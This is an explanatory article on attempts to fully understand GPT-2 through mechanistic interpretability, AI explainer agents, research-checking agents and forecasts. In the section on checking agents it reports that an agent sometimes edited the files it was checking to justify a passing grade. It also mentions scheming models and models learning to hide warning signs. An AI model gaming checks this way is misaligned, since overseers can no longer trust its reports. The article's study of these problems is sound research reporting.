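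None of this shows that GPT-2 is impossible to understand. Google DeepMind called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and did not ask others to stop pursuing it. But the pragmatic approach gives researchers little reason to finish explaining GPT-2, which doesn't recognize safety tests or do most of the other things the team wants to study. The team also wants to judge ambitious research by its usefulness on practical tasks rather than by how closely an explanation reproduces the network. By that measure, explaining the last few per cent of GPT-2's performance would be of very little use.

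### The case for continuing

Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, with an analogy from programming. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but when they use a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, two theories about an AI model may predict the same outward behaviour, for example when one theory is that the model is scheming. Researchers would then have to look inside the model to tell which is right.

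Gao's other reason was that future AI will probably be very different from today's models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. One reader added that pragmatic methods typically find a warning sign and then try to remove it, which can teach models to hide the sign. This reader admitted that ambitious research looked very limited so far, but thought it should count as promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort, "plus maybe lots of AI labour". Another reader proposed a research lab that would fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

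These are good reasons to study small models thoroughly, but they don't require a complete explanation of GPT-2. If researchers learned most of the general lessons from the first thousand mechanisms they explained, explaining the rest would add little, and they would probably move on to another model.

By November 2026, the disagreement had become a division of labour. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research programmes and say none is best for every purpose. Ambitious work continued through the year, including Goodfire's decomposition of a small language model and ARC's contest. But many 2026 papers on GPT-2 small used it mainly as a convenient model for testing new methods.

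### Training models to explain other models

If people have better things to do, AI systems might finish the work for them. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who found the name circuit, proposed this as an alternative to both approaches in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also published in December 2025. He thought that pragmatic researchers paid too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious goal might be impossible. His plan has three parts:

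1. Choose a task that requires knowledge of a network's insides, such as predicting what will happen if someone disables certain neurons.
2. Train an AI assistant on a very large number of examples of this task.
3. Design the assistant so that people can get at what it has learned.

GPT-2 would be a convenient subject because it takes little compute to run, so researchers could generate almost unlimited examples. Steinhardt expects that a large enough assistant with enough data would approach a complete understanding of the network. People would benefit by asking the assistant questions, so the plan still aims for complete understanding but no longer requires a person to have it.

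### How well AI agents explain circuits

When GPT-4 labelled the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, people designed every step. AI agents can now plan and run their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six known circuits and asked it to work out what each component did. Three of the circuits, for names, years and acronyms, came from GPT-2 small. The agent could look at where heads attend, convert activity into token scores and patch activations. It used these tools about 14 times per component.

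At that rate, an agent would need about 525,000 tool calls to examine every head and neuron in GPT-2 small for one task. That is far too much work for a person but feasible for software, so labour may soon stop being the main obstacle. It is harder to know whether the agent's explanations are right.

The agent's explanations often matched the published ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any data, it listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads from memory. During the experiments, it had never mentioned recognizing the task. A version that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well as the agent.

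The researchers mixed random noise into the experimental results for the name task to test whether the agent used its evidence. Its explanations became much worse only when more than 70% of each result was noise. The agent therefore used the evidence, but its memory may have helped when the evidence was poor.

Sometimes the published explanation was the problem. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160m as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The team then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

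*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoided the memory problem by testing agents on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs. One, for example, outputs the fraction of letters so far that have been "x". The agents received five input-output examples and a list of the components involved, but no description of the task. For each component, they made observations, proposed a hypothesis, tried to test it by intervening, and then assigned the component to one of five categories. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 44% of the time.

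The last column of the table is from a separate test on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers.

| Model behind the agent | Category correct | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Task identified | Code ran without errors | Llama components correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
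| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. Some experiments didn't test the claim in question, and in others the code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only about half of its code ran.

Gemini was the best at identifying the tasks of the small transformers, but seven of its ten descriptions of the Llama circuit were wrong. It often labeled a component a cause of the answer just because the component's activity was related to the answer. The small transformers averaged only two components each, so success with them is weak evidence of success with GPT-2's larger circuits.

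An agent can also get the right answer without looking inside the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It identified the task as often as the structured agent did, but intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four others, it never loaded the network and guessed from the examples.

### AI agents that check research

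If agents produce explanations faster than people can review them, other agents may have to review them. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues presented an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one inconsistency, such as a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

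Some of the AI agents' mistakes concerned behaviours that researchers had already explained in GPT-2. One agent tried to replicate the name circuit and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. Another agent, working on acronyms, reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full set was 0.72.

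The checking agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its judgements. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found and reported 51 that they had missed. It usually finished within half an hour for the AI agents' projects and within about an hour for the human ones, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project. When Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%.

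These results are encouraging, but only one expert reviewed each project, and the experts also helped write the paper. Some disagreements were about minor points, such as whether repeated code is a fault. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that it could justify a passing grade. Stricter instructions almost stopped this, but the problem shows that people can't leave the checking entirely to an agent.

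Companies have released stronger models since these three studies, so agents can probably do better now. Better models tend to solve problems like crashing code. Recall from training data may become a bigger problem, because newer models were probably trained on more text about GPT-2. When an agent reports that head 9.9 copies names, researchers will need to know whether it found this through its own experiments or recalled it.

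### Activation verbalizers

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another network's internal activity in English. A researcher can give it the network's activity at one position in a text, which is a list of numbers, and ask what it represents. Barez and colleagues describe a simple version, Patchscopes, in which a model verbalizes its own activity. The researcher gives the model a pattern such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces its activity at the question mark with the activity they want to explain. The model then continues the text, ideally with a word for whatever that activity represents. But the inserted activity can be so unlike the model's normal activity at that point that the description becomes unreliable.

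A method called LatentQA trains a separate verbalizer to answer questions about a target model's activity. Researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and record its activity. They pair this record with a question about how the model will answer and a correct reply, which in this case mentions a tone of self-assured victory. After training on many such examples, the verbalizer can answer questions about activity that wasn't in those examples.

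The main worry is that a verbalizer may reconstruct the original text and then guess at what a model would plausibly do with it. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such failures to be severe and common. For example, a verbalizer reading GPT-2 small's activity at the end of "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to" might recover the sentence and explain that the model is avoiding the name that appears twice. That would sound right, and a researcher with no other evidence would have no reason to doubt it, but GPT-2 small relies mostly on where the repeated name first appeared.

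Steinhardt's example, the Predictive Concept Decoder, is meant to make such answers easier to check. One part of the assistant reduces the target's activity to a short list of concepts, and another part answers questions using only that list. People can read the list to see what an answer was based on, but they still don't know how the first part chose the concepts or how the second part used them. The assistant is also a neural network, and one that can discuss GPT-2 in fluent English would probably be much larger than GPT-2. It would be a useful source of answers about GPT-2, but people would then have a second network to explain.

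### Following, checking and trusting an explanation

If an AI system claimed to have completely explained GPT-2 small, whether people then understood GPT-2 would depend on what they could do with the explanation.

A person follows an explanation if they can go through the reasoning themselves and apply it to a new case. Someone who has learned how the modular addition network works, for example, can calculate which wrong answers will score nearly as high as the right one. But an explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong, as most of GPT-4's labels for neurons were.

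Checking an explanation means confirming that it passes a test, which a person can do without understanding the explanation. For example, a computer could run Gao's replacement tests, or a proof checker could confirm that GPT-2 reaches a certain accuracy on a precisely defined set of texts. The person would still need to understand the test and its limits.

Trusting an explanation requires even less, since a person may accept it only because the system has been right before. People who rely on a verbalizer are mostly in this position. Their trust may be reasonable, as a patient's trust in a doctor can be, but they understand GPT-2 no better than the patient understands medicine.

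People understand GPT-2 in the ordinary sense only if they can follow an explanation of how it works and have good evidence that the explanation is correct. Some technical standards for full understanding, including ARC's, require less, so AI systems might meet one while people still couldn't say how GPT-2 works.

There could also be an in-between case, such as an explanation with 100,000 short parts, each of which a person could follow. Nobody could remember them all, but people could look up any part they needed, and a computer could test whether the parts together reproduce GPT-2. People could also check a random sample by hand. A sample of 300 parts would include at least one mistake about 95% of the time if 1% of the parts were wrong, but only about 3% of the time if ten of the 100,000 were wrong. Such an explanation would be enough for most purposes, but it wouldn't resolve Rohin Shah's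 objection that an unexamined part could make an answer wrong.

Much depends on what researchers train the assistants to do. Steinhardt suggests rewarding them for making claims that people can test, or for how well a person performs with their help. Involving people in training is slow, so he adds that another language model could stand in for the person. The assistant might then learn to give explanations that suit a language model, which can read much more at once than a person can.

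### Forecasts

On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, the market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026. This number is nearly useless as a forecast of whether people will fully understand GPT-2, although the market's question seems almost the same.

Under its rules, the market resolves "yes" once the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2 is solved, and stays open until then. The title asks for a percentage, so 33% could be read as the share of GPT-2 that researchers have explained, but the market can't settle on a percentage. Although the page gives a closing date of 2055, the rules don't provide for a "no", so people who bet against success can profit only by selling to another trader. One user pointed out the mismatch between the title and the rules and suggested starting again with a different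 market.

The market's rules are also unclear about what counts as success. One passage requires researchers to understand "the majority" of GPT-2's computations, while another requires full understanding. The market is about the "standard" GPT-2, but OpenAI released four sizes. Even if researchers succeed, they might take a long time to agree that they have, since they have argued for years about a one-layer network that adds numbers.

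Hardly anyone has bet on this question on Manifold. The price was 36% with six traders in April 2025, 35% with seven by September, and 33% with eight in April 2026. One person could have caused such a small drop.

Gao set up a separate market on whether ambitious interpretability will succeed by 2028, wanting it to show whether people believe in this line of research. One commenter objected that someone could bet against the deadline and still think the work worthwhile. A low price would therefore not mean that people had given up on the goal. A success also counts even if AI assistants do much of the work, and another commenter expected any success to depend very heavily on such help, so a high price might mainly reflect confidence in AI.

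Eric Ho, the founder of Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he predicted that people would fully decode neural networks by 2028. His company sells interpretability tools, so this is partly a sales pitch. Goodfire's own decomposition of a small language model in April 2026 was far from a full explanation.

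Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, set a much lower bar in his prediction market. People bet on whether anyone will have found even one new kind of cognitive pattern inside a language model by the end of 2026, and he alone will judge the result. An earlier experiment had made a model called GPT-J respond as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Yudkowsky didn't think this should count, because early AI programs could already store such facts. He thought it would have been more interesting to know how GPT-J uses the fact to give directions from Berlin, which the experiment didn't explain.

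A resolved prediction market gives some idea of the field's past pace. In December 2022, Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was based on the number of problems with recorded work. That number rose from 12 in July 2023 to 29 at the start of 2025, so the market resolved at 14%. It had only eight traders, but their opinions didn't affect the result.

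An entry for one of those 29 problems shows only that someone had worked on it, not that they had solved it. The count may be too low, because it depends on people keeping the lists up to date, and one of the 29 appeared in only one of the two lists. At that pace of about one new entry a month, the remaining 171 would take until 2039. AI agents could make this much faster, but even a complete list would not show that every problem had been solved.
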